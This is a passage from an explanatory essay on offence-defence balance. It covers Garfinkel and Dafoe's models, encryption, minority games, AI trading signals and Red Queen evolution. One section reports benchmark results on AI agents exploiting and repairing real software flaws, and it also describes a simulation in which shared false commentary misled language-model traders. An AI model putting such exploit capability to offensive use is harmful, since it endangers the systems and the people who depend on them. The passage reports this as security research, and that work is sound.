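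Their model of an invasion makes the argument exact. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker sends its troops through as few points as will hold them, and loses two soldiers for every defender at those points. With one division on each side, the attacker sends its whole division to one point, where it meets 0.1 of a division, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. With five divisions on each side, the defender has half a division at every point, which is just enough to stop a full division attacking there.

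Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has N flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and repairs them. The number that the attacker can still use is, on average,

A × (N − D) / N

If N is 10, the two models give these results:

| Investment by each side | Divisions that break through | Flaws the attacker can still use |
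|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and the defender both search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once both search a lot, the defender repairs nearly every flaw before the attacker can use it.

Four conditions together are enough to produce this rise and fall. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Until then, the attacker must have gaps to exploit. Finally, the attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

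The Normandy landings of 1944 seem to meet the conditions. The Allies misled the German army about where they would land, so it had to spread its troops across many possible sites. The Allies were also near the limit of what they could usefully land, and one of the five beaches was congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have held every plausible site more easily. If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything. Nobody can test either claim, but both follow from the same reasoning as the table.

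Missile attacks on ships probably fail the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, half the interceptors work, and every missile that gets past them hits. The ship would take 5 hits on average from 10 missiles, and 50 from 100. The share that gets through stays the same, but a ship that survives 5 hits may well not survive 50. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever block every approach with interceptors, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might be able to, because they could hover, coordinate their movements and stop several attackers in turn.

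### Why faster computers favour a good cipher

In encryption, extra computing power for everyone can favour the defence at every level. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of bits. If the cipher is well designed, no known way to read the message without the key is much faster than trying every possible key (a brute-force search). A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search.

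Longer keys add very little work for the people who use them. AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, scrambles each block of a message in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key means roughly 40% more work for the user, but it multiplies the number of possible keys an attacker has to search by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

Now suppose everyone's computers become 1,000 times faster at the same price. Someone searching for a key can try 1,000 times as many, but making the key ten bits longer multiplies the number of possible keys by 1,024, which cancels the gain. The users need only a tiny part of their own added computing power to handle the longer key. The equal improvement helps them because the computation needed to use a key grows slowly with its length, while the computation needed to search for it grows exponentially.

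This works only if users can lengthen the key. They can't do that for a message they have already sent, and anyone who kept a copy can wait for faster computers. DES, which became an American government standard in 1977, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days. Passwords have a similar weakness, because people have to remember them and human memory doesn't improve when computers do.

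New mathematics can also undo the advantage. RSA, a method that lets strangers exchange secrets, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Mathematicians know much faster ways to do this than trying every possibility, so RSA keys need thousands of bits. A large enough quantum computer could find the factors quickly, whereas the best known quantum search would only halve the effective length of an AES key. So the argument for the defence covers gains in computing power, but not necessarily in mathematical insight. Even a perfect cipher doesn't help if an attacker can get the key through a flaw in the surrounding software or from someone who gives it away.

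### AI for those who repair flaws and those who exploit them

Software security is a direct test of these ideas, because the same AI models can help attackers or defenders. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files on their own, could exploit and repair 40 real flaws in 25 systems. Given a description of the flaw and up to three attempts, OpenAI's o3 model, working in the company's own coding tool, repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%.

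These figures seem to favour defenders, but they depended heavily on the software the models worked with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in Anthropic's coding tool, repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. In a simpler set-up that Zhang and colleagues built, a version of the same model exploited 67.5%, while no agent there repaired more than 60%. Any claim that a model is better at defence or attack should therefore specify the software it works with.

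Without a description of the flaw, even the best agent found one in only 12.5% of the systems' test cases. Later tests showed the same difficulty. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that an earlier test on smart contracts, which are programs that handle money on a blockchain, had identified discovery as the main bottleneck. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 920 real flaws and found that they were good at repairs but still struggled to find flaws and demonstrate them. Attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw first, so a model that gets better at finding them helps both sides, and what happens next depends on who acts sooner.

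Repair scores have risen since 2025, though some of them probably overstate the models' ability. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of an older set of 300 repair tasks. The flaws in that set and their official repairs were public, so the model may have remembered some of the answers. Each task also tested the repair against only one known attack.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *CWE-bench*. They put new flaws into real programs and didn't tell the agents their type, location or number. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 58%, at about four cents per attempt, which is cheap enough for routine use.

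Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also explain why defence is harder to measure than attack. An attack has succeeded if it works, but a repair that blocks one attack can still allow a similar one or break the program. A defender also has to repair every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The researchers' test has no matching score for attack, so it shows how good the models are at defence but not which side they help more.

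*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied AI agents in live contests where they had to break into other systems and protect their own. The success rates for defence and for breaking in did not differ significantly when a defence counted only if the protected service kept running. This is evidence against a large advantage for attackers in that setting, though a modest one could have gone unnoticed.

#### More attacks, but not a larger share

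Results outside the laboratory can be read in two ways. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives figures from Google's threat researchers. The number of flaws made public each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The researchers saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, or nearly 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month.

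But attackers used only about 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. The previous year's share was probably similar. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) counts 48,244 flaws published in 2025, and the 127 that attackers used are 0.26% of that. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different organisations and attackers have had less time to use the flaws from 2026. As with the missiles, the share barely changed while the number of successful attacks rose. A software company might cite the share as a sign that it is keeping up, but the number matters more to a hospital that has to deal with the attacks.

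Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks defenders have gained more than attackers so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports his finding that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, about the same rate as for other flaws. The share of all exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026. Defenders also seem to be repairing flaws faster. The security company Synack reported that the average repair took 38 days in 2025, down from 63 the year before.

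Attackers have become faster too. Garrity found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its known use in an attack fell from 120 days to 80. Faster repairs may not help if attackers can find flaws before they are published. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find an unpublished flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before a repair was available. If this is common, developers can no longer rely on keeping a flaw secret while they prepare the repair.

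#### Doubling the speed of both sides

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models what happens when both sides speed up. In the model, an open flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers. Each uses the flaw once and leaves. Defenders must discover the flaw and then work through a queue of repairs. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they get through the queue.

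In their example, attackers attract others at a rate of 0.40 and leave at a rate of 0.25, so their number grows at a rate of 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and get through the queue at 0.20. The formula gives an average of 34 attacks per flaw. Cosandal and colleagues then double the rates of attacker arrival, discovery and repair. Attackers still leave at the same rate, so their growth rises to 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. This exceeds the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the average becomes infinite. Each flaw still suffers a finite number of attacks, but a few remain undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no limit.

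AI that makes both sides twice as fast can mean more attacks, fewer attacks or no change, depending on what stays fixed. If attackers also use flaws and leave twice as fast, the same formula gives about 7 attacks per flaw instead of 34. If new flaws appear twice as fast as well, the average returns to 34, because every rate has doubled and the same events happen in half the time.

Equal access to AI also doesn't guarantee equal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open which side AI will help more. It notes that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which covers organisations slow to adopt new defences, points out that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If attackers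 are limited by labour, AI could increase the number of attacks without finding any new flaws.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defence eventually wins if it finds most flaws faster than new ones appear. The rate at which flaws were published was still rising in August 2026, so there was no sign that defenders were running out of flaws to find. This suggests software may still be at the stage where attackers can benefit when both sides search more.

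How soon that changes depends partly on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap favours the defender, because the defender can repair a flaw that both sides find. Results from CWE-bench suggest that AI models tend to find the same flaws. The three leading agents each solved between 193 and 198 of the 250 tasks in at least one of four attempts. All three solved 159 of the same tasks, compared with about 120 expected if their successes had been independent. Some of the overlap must come from tasks that are easy for any capable agent, but an attacker with a similar model would probably find the flaws in those tasks too.

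## What happens to an advantage when the whole crowd gets smarter?

When an attacker and a defender find the same software flaw, the defender benefits. But when everyone in a crowd makes the same choice, they can all end up worse off. A driver who works out that a side road is quicker than the main road saves time only if most other drivers haven't worked it out too.

The minority game is a simple model of this problem. In each round, an odd number of agents each pick one of two sides without consulting one another, and those on the less crowded side win a point. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the game in 1997, building on the economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about El Farol, a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't full. With 251 agents, at most 125 can win in any round, so the average success rate is always below 50%.

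### One agent that was nearly always right

Wakeling and Bak (2001), in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, had small neural networks play the game. Each network receives a list of the winning sides in the last few turns, and the length of the list is the network's memory. A middle layer of neurons links this list to two outputs, one for each side. If the network wins, its connections stay the same, so it repeats what worked. If it loses, the program weakens the connections behind that choice by a random amount, so it may try something else.

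In one experiment, 251 agents had memories spread evenly from 1 to 8 turns, and each had 48 middle neurons. Over 20,000 turns, agents with longer memories did better, up to a point, but none reached a 50% success rate, so they would all have done better by tossing coins.

Wakeling and Bak gave 250 agents a memory of 2 and one "rogue" agent a memory of 3. The rogue picked the winning side about 99.8% of the time.

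A longer memory wasn't always enough. A rogue with a memory of 8 failed to beat coin-tossing against 250 agents with a memory of 4. Four turns have 16 possible histories, but eight have 256, far too many for 48 neurons to handle. In further games, the rogue had a memory of 5 and every agent had between 64 and 256 neurons. Wakeling and Bak concluded that a rogue needs only one extra turn of memory, provided it has enough neurons to use it.

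The rogue wins because the other agents are predictable. Suppose they all remember two turns, and side 0 has just won twice. The first time this happens, they choose at random and split about evenly. The next time, the previous winners repeat their choice, while the previous losers choose at random again, so about half of them join the winners. About three quarters of the agents are now on the side that won last time, which means that it loses. If x is the share of agents who won after a given history, the share who win the next time it comes up is

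(1 − x) / 2

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, and eventually settles at one third. So about two thirds of the agents end up losing each turn, although they never communicate and each is only trying to learn from its mistakes.

The same rule explains why one more turn of memory is enough to predict the winner. Each time a given history recurs, the winning side switches. If the crowd remembers two turns, the winners eventually repeat in a cycle of eight, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. After two zeros, the next winner is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, so an agent that remembers two turns can't tell which will win. An agent that remembers three turns can predict every result, because each three-turn history always leads to the same winner. For example, after 0, 0, 0 the next winner is always 1, and after 1, 0, 0 it is always 0.

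The rogue's strategy works only while rogues are rare and the rest of the crowd is uniform. In the mixed population, agents with long memories also tended to make the same choices as each other, which cancelled most of their advantage. When Wakeling and Bak gave the majority a range of memories, even a lone rogue's success fell considerably, because it had to predict several crowds at once.

There is some dispute about how much memory matters in Challet and Zhang's original game, where agents choose from fixed strategies. *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* reports that the game's distinctive features don't depend on the agents' memory. But *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game* found that agents with large memories can average more than 50% when they play alongside agents with small ones, and that the effect disappears if the agents receive a random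 history. The two results are compatible if memory matters mainly when some agents have more of it than others.

More sophisticated players don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested agents built on language models in a similar game and found that they coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines.

### Was the rogue more intelligent?

Wakeling and Bak point out that we can't tell whether one of their agents will succeed unless we know which other agents it will face. They conclude that its intelligence also depends on those other agents, and that success and intelligence "cannot be separated".

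We can test that conclusion by filling the whole game with exact copies of the rogue. They would crowd together like any other uniform population, and each would eventually win about a third of the time. If success and intelligence were the same, the rogue would have become much less intelligent without any change to its program. Yet it would be as capable as before by an absolute measure, its ability to predict a recorded sequence. Given the repeating cycle 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, it could still learn to predict every number, which an agent with a memory of 2 could not do.

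Wakeling and Bak's conclusion has another difficulty. A coin-tosser would have done better than every agent in the mixed population, so by their conclusion it would have been the most intelligent player there. But they suggest elsewhere in the paper that a truly intelligent system must change how it decides in response to feedback. A coin-tosser doesn't do that, so if they are right, intelligence involves something besides success.

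They also acknowledge that agents can be compared objectively, for example on memory and neurons, and they use these comparisons to explain why some rogues win and others don't. The experiment shows that the *payoff* from intelligence depends on the crowd. They also argue that nobody can say whether Albert Einstein or the polar explorer Ernest Shackleton was more intelligent, but that argument is about the choice of tasks, and results from the minority game can't settle it.

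### Why prices can't reveal everything

Stock markets resemble the minority game in that a forecast earns money only if other people haven't already acted on it. If every investor knows that a share selling for $100 is worth $110, they bid the price up to $110, and nobody who buys after that profits from knowing it.

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that this process cannot make prices perfectly accurate if information costs money. If prices already reflected everything research could find, someone who paid for research would do no better than someone who looked up the price for free. Nobody would then pay for research, and prices would have no findings to reflect. But if nobody did research, the first person to start could make large profits. The market settles in between, with prices just inaccurate enough for researchers to recover their costs.

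Prices can stay inaccurate because some people trade for reasons unrelated to what the shares are worth, such as selling them to buy a house. When a price falls, onlookers can't be sure whether a researcher has found bad news or somebody needed cash.

Suppose research costs each firm $1 million a year, and the firms that do it share $20 million in trading profits equally. New firms enter until there are 20, each just covering its costs. If better computers halve the cost of research for everyone, another 20 firms can enter before each again just covers its costs. Prices now reflect the work of twice as many firms, but none of them is better off. (The shared profits would probably shrink too, since more accurate prices leave fewer mistakes to exploit.) A firm that could do the same research for $400,000 would still make $100,000 a year, but only while its costs stayed below everyone else's.

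### Better fund managers, same returns

Managers of active mutual funds, who try to beat the market by choosing which shares to hold, seem to have become more skilled without beating it by more. *Scale and Skill in Active Management* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2015) studied 3,126 American funds from 1979 to 2011 and estimated that the average fund's skill rose from 0.24% a month to 0.42%. But the funds' returns before fees, compared with those of suitable market indexes, showed no upward trend.

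Pástor and colleagues measure a fund's skill as the extra return it would earn on its first dollar if it had no competitors. This separates skill from success, which Wakeling and Bak thought impossible. Nobody can observe a market without competitors, so they had to estimate how much competition reduces returns and add that amount back. They found that when active funds' holdings grew by one percentage point of the stock market's value, a fund's return fell by about 0.03 percentage points a month, or almost 0.4 a year. They estimate that if those holdings had not grown by 14.4 percentage points over the period, average returns in 2011 would have been almost half a percentage point a month higher.

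Part of the measured rise in skill therefore depends on the correction. If two funds earned the same returns, one in the 1980s and the other in the 2000s, the later fund gets a higher skill score because it faced a larger industry. Comparing funds within the same month avoids this problem, because they all faced an industry of the same size. In those comparisons, funds up to three years old beat funds more than ten years old by an average of 0.9% a year. Pástor and colleagues suggest that new managers may be better educated or better at using new technology. A fund's returns tended to fall as it aged and more skilled competitors arrived.

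Their explanation is that a larger industry has more money competing for the same opportunities. This differs slightly from saying that smarter rivals cancelled the gains in skill, because industry size measures how much money active funds hold. A large inflow of money into funds with equally skilled managers would lower returns too.

#### Why luck can matter more as skill rises

The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls a related effect the paradox of skill. As people get better at something, the differences between them often shrink, and luck then decides more of the results. For example, if two managers each add the roll of a die to their skill and the higher total wins, the rolls matter more when their skills are close.

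| The managers' skills | Better manager wins | Tie | Better manager loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 33 of 36 rolls | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| 10 and 9 | 21 of 36 rolls | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 |

Both managers have improved, and the die is the same as before. But the better manager now loses 28% of the time instead of 3%, because a die roll can overcome a one-point gap much more easily than a four-point gap.

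The effect comes from the smaller gap, not from the higher level of skill. If both managers had gained three points, to 10 and 6, the odds would be the same as at the start. So the paradox applies only where skills converge, and Pástor and colleagues' estimates suggest that fund managers' skills did not. The cutoff score for the best tenth of funds rose from 0.98% to 1.23% a month, while the cutoff for the worst tenth hardly changed. Luck may still explain much of the difference between two funds in a given year, but converging skill does not explain the industry's flat returns well.

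### Do AI trading signals wear out?

Language models offer a newer test, because they suddenly gave many investors a cheap way to interpret the news. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, updated October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4 whether each of about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies was good or bad for the company's share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024. The version of GPT-4 they used had no training data from after September 2021, so it couldn't have learned what happened next.

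They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares after good overnight news and betting against shares after bad news, opening each position when the market opened and closing it the same day. The average gain was 0.34% a day before trading costs. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which compares the average return with how much returns vary, fell steadily.

| Period | Sharpe ratio, per year |
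|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

The crowding argument would predict this decline. As more investors act on the same reading of a headline, the price moves sooner, so there is less to gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence "suggestive" and acknowledge that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

The dates give a stronger reason for doubt. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, and the study used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. Few investors could have been trading on signals like these when most of the decline happened. The short periods also make the figures imprecise. By a common rule of thumb, the random error in a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which is 2 for one quarter and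 about 1.5 for five months. The overall decline is probably real, but any one of the three steps could be mostly chance.

Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low trading costs, such as market makers, could have exploited the pattern. Most people may therefore never have had an advantage to lose.

In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave six language models headlines from 2023 and 2024. They found that share prices absorbed much, and perhaps all, of the information in the models' assessments on the first trading day. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, which start earlier, the adjustment took about two days. Prices may have begun to react faster, although the two studies used different models and methods.

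*Trading with the Devil* (2025) studied TimesFM, a model that forecasts sequences of numbers. The researchers retrained it every week on the latest twelve months of data, yet its estimated Sharpe ratio declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. They suggest the market was absorbing signals from models of this kind. If people using TimesFM were the cause, one might expect the decline to have sped up when the model was published, but it didn't.

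Meng and Chen (2026) make a much more precise claim in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*. They calculate that a trading signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with 5 to 7 years before AI. These figures come from a mathematical model in which 70% of institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar. They tested the model on simulated portfolios and returns, so the tests show what would happen if the assumptions were right, not how quickly real signals have decayed.

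#### How similar are the models?

The speed of any decay depends on whether different AI systems reach the same conclusions, just as the rogue's success depended on how uniform the crowd was. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found substantial disagreement among their six models. For example, when a cinema chain sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models predicted that the news would raise its share price the next day, and two predicted that it would lower it.

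Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that more capable models behave more alike. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remainder was more similar between pairs of capable models than between pairs of weaker ones. The finding rests on only 21 pairs of models, but it suggests that the disagreement Cheng and colleagues found may shrink as models improve.

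Investors who all use the same chatbot may form more similar opinions, even if different chatbots disagree. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared normal trading with trading during ChatGPT outages. Measures of disagreement among small investors rose during the outages, which suggests that ChatGPT normally makes their opinions more similar.

### Who gains when the edge disappears?

When traders lose an advantage, some of the money they would have made goes to the people they used to trade with. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's data, shares with bad overnight news fell by another 0.26% on average between the market's open and close. Someone who bought $10,000 of these shares at the open lost about $26 by the close. If prices already reflected the news when the market opened, the buyer would keep that $26 and the trader betting against the shares would no longer earn it.

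People who never read financial news benefit in the same way. Someone saving for a pension through an index fund, which holds the whole market, pays no analysts but buys and sells at prices that reflect their work. Companies that sell new shares to pay for a factory can also benefit if investors judge their prospects more accurately. This second gain doesn't depend on anyone outperforming others.

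Cheap tools may also help some small investors directly. In WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), accounting professor Xiumin Martin says ChatGPT appears to be narrowing the information gap between large institutions and some of these investors. With a narrower gap, small investors lose less to better-informed traders, even if they still can't beat the market.

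These gains depend on the crowd being right. The more random traders Ross and colleagues replaced with language models in a simulated market, the closer prices stayed to true value. They then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the published estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Adding more models now increased the error, because they had all received the same false information.

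## What does evolution show about rivals that keep improving?

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen published an analysis of how long groups of organisms lasted in the fossil record. According to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017), he had wanted to show that groups become more likely to die out as they get older. He found instead that age made no difference.

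Van Valen used the lifespans of about 25,000 groups, such as genera (sets of closely related species) and families (sets of related genera). An online textbook chapter, Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, gives one of his examples. Among the brachiopods, which are shellfish that look rather like clams, 180 extinct families lasted at least 10 million years, and only four of those lasted more than 250 million. If a family's risk of dying out never changes, the number left after a time t is

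N(t) = N₀ × e^(−rt)

where N₀ is the number at the start and r is the risk per unit of time. The number then halves at regular intervals, and the two brachiopod figures fit a half-life of about 44 million years. On a graph that shows every halving as the same drop, a constant risk gives a straight line. The line would flatten with time if old families were safer, and steepen if they wore out. Van Valen's lines were nearly straight, though steeper for some kinds of organism than for others.

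This was a puzzle, because one might expect a family to survive better than a newcomer after 200 million years of natural selection. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist partly of other species, which are adapting too. If gazelles become faster, cheetahs go hungry until they also become faster, and the gazelles are then in as much danger as before. He called this the Red Queen's hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. Several journals, including *Nature*, rejected the paper, so Van Valen founded a journal and published it there (Solé, 2022: *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*).

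Van Valen's *Energy and Evolution* (1976) stated the hypothesis more exactly. Sunlight absorbed by one plant in a forest is lost to the others, and animals compete in the same way for the energy stored in plants. Van Valen defined a species' fitness as roughly the amount of this energy it controls. If the total supply is fixed, one species' gain must therefore equal the combined loss of the species it interacts with. This balance applies to energy and not to capabilities, so every animal in the forest could run faster than its ancestors did while each species' share of the energy stayed the same.

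Straight survival lines can arise without competition, so they don't prove that rivals cause extinctions. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, notes that the same pattern describes the lengths of phone calls and the decay of unstable isotopes. Random droughts that killed old and new species alike would also produce it. The dispute over whether extinction risk is independent of a species' age is therefore separate from the dispute over what causes extinctions.

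### Are old groups safer?

Žliobaitė tested the law on individual species of mammals, which she believes nobody had done systematically before. In the six largest orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates, the lines were convincingly straight.

By contrast, Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008) found in *The Red Queen Revisited* that older marine genera were less likely to die out than younger ones in most periods of the last half-billion years or so. Older genera tend to contain more species and occupy larger areas, but these traits didn't fully explain their lower risk. The risk fell most steeply with age among the youngest genera and didn't fall with age among the older ones. The researchers warn that gaps in the fossil record, or the way biologists define genera, could have produced some of the pattern.

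The pattern can also arise without any genus becoming better at surviving. Suppose 100 tough genera each have a 10% risk of dying out in every period, and 100 fragile ones have a 50% risk. The average risk starts at 30%. After one period, about 90 tough genera and 50 fragile ones are left, and the average risk falls to 24%. After two, it is 19%. Old genera are safer on average because most of the fragile ones have died out.

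Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, checked whether this effect is large enough. In their model, whether a genus survives each extinction event depends on its fixed toughness and on chance. By adjusting only the importance of chance, they accounted for 64% of the variation in survival across 84 events. Letting toughness change with age barely improved the fit, and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero.

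If they are right, Van Valen's law doesn't accurately describe marine genera, but part of the idea behind it survives. Age and extinction risk are related, yet the typical genus doesn't become more resistant to extinction as it ages. This still doesn't show that rivals are the reason. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, adds that the Red Queen hypothesis is compatible with a higher risk for young species, which may, for example, live in only a small area.

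The law may also apply only in stable periods. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports that among fossil insects, a group's age had no effect on its risk of extinction during two such periods. In the mass extinction between them, about 252 million years ago, older groups were more likely to disappear, perhaps because they had adapted to conditions that no longer existed.

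### Rivals or the climate?

The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named the alternative to the Red Queen hypothesis the Court Jester hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, species arise and die out mainly because of unpredictable changes in their physical surroundings, such as the climate, so a species can die out even if none of its competitors has improved.

Digital Atlas of Ancient Life takes this side, pointing out that lions and hyenas have fought over the same parts of Africa for about 3 million years without either changing much in form. It also objects that extinction rates have varied enormously over time, most obviously in mass extinctions. This counts against a steady extinction rate, but Van Valen's claim about age would still hold if a catastrophe killed old and young groups in equal proportion.

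Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest that rivals and climate matter at different stages of a genus's history. In the fossil record, a typical genus of large mammals spreads to more places, peaks and then declines. They measured competition by the average number of genera found at each site, and environmental change by the height of the animals' teeth, which reflects plant growth. The table shows how each measure correlates with the proportion of genera peaking or dying out in each period.

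| Region (number of periods) | Peaks and competition | Peaks and environment | Extinctions and competition | Extinctions and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America (18) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Europe (13) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Turkana, East Africa (6) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

In North America and Europe, competition is associated with the end of a genus's expansion, and environmental change with its extinction. A genus may stop spreading because of its rivals, lose range, and then die out in a period of harsh climate that a more widespread genus would have survived. The Turkana figures don't separate the two causes, but they cover only six periods, which is too few to expect a clear result. Counting neighbouring genera is also a crude way to measure competition, since two genera at the same site may eat different things.

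The answer may also depend on the timescale. Solé explains that, on a combined view, rivals should matter most over short periods, while climate and the movement of continents should matter more over long ones. Biologists can study only the short periods by experiment.

### Bringing old enemies back to life

The water flea *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean, produces eggs that can lie dormant in mud for decades. One of its parasites, the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, castrates its host and releases its spores only after the host dies. *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring* notes that these spores can also stay infective for decades. A pond floor can therefore hold dated samples of both host and parasite.

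In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues hatched water fleas from successive layers of mud in a Belgian pond and exposed them to parasites from the same layer, an earlier layer and a later one. Watching only hosts and parasites from the same year would not have told them what kind of contest it was. If both sides improved equally, the infection rate would stay the same, but it could also stay the same if neither improved and each merely kept changing. Matches between different years can separate these cases. Here are two imaginary sets of results for water fleas from one layer:

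| | Infected by earlier parasites | Infected by parasites of their own time | Infected by later parasites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides make lasting progress | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Both sides keep changing, without lasting progress | 45% | 60% | 45% |

In the first row, later parasites are better at infecting any host, so they do best against hosts from the past. In the second row, parasites are good at infecting the hosts they live among but lose that ability as the hosts change.

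Decaestecker and colleagues found the second pattern. On average, parasites infected water fleas of their own time more easily than those from earlier or later layers. Infection in this species depends on a match between host type and parasite type. When one type of host becomes common, the parasites that can infect it spread. That host then becomes rarer, another type takes its place, and parasites that can infect the new type spread after a delay. *Uncovering the Genomic Basis of Infection Through Co-genomic Sequencing* describes this delayed cycle as the Red Queen model of coevolution. The cycle resembles rock-paper-scissors more than a race, so a single rating for each parasite would be misleading.

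But the harm that an infection did to the host rose steadily from the time the parasite first appeared in the mud, and so did the parasite's own success. This happened even as the hosts it could infect changed in cycles.

A laboratory contest can look more like the first row. In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported that bacteria evolving alongside a virus tended to resist viruses from earlier generations but not from later ones, so both sides were improving. In 2011 Alex Hall and colleagues found that this kind of progress slowed as the experiment went on and gave way to cycles like those in the pond. One possible reason is that adding more defences, or ways round them, eventually does more harm than good.

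### The same flask for 50,000 generations

In 1988 Richard Lenski, a microbiologist then at the University of California, Irvine, began an experiment on evolution without enemies. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population into a fresh flask with the same small supply of sugar. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over between six and seven generations, before the sugar runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later.

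To measure progress, they put evolved bacteria in a flask with the ancestor and compare how fast the two multiply. The ancestor does the same job as the frozen chess program on a rating list. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70% faster than the ancestor when the two competed. They described the gains with the formula

fitness = (1 + bt)^a

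where t is the number of generations and the ancestor's fitness is 1. If we choose a = 0.095 and b = 0.005, which roughly reproduce the results, fitness is 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.45 after 10,000 and 1.69 after 50,000. Progress keeps slowing down, but the formula has no ceiling. Wiser and colleagues compared it with a curve that does level off. When they fitted both to the first 20,000 generations only, the formula without a ceiling predicted the later results better.

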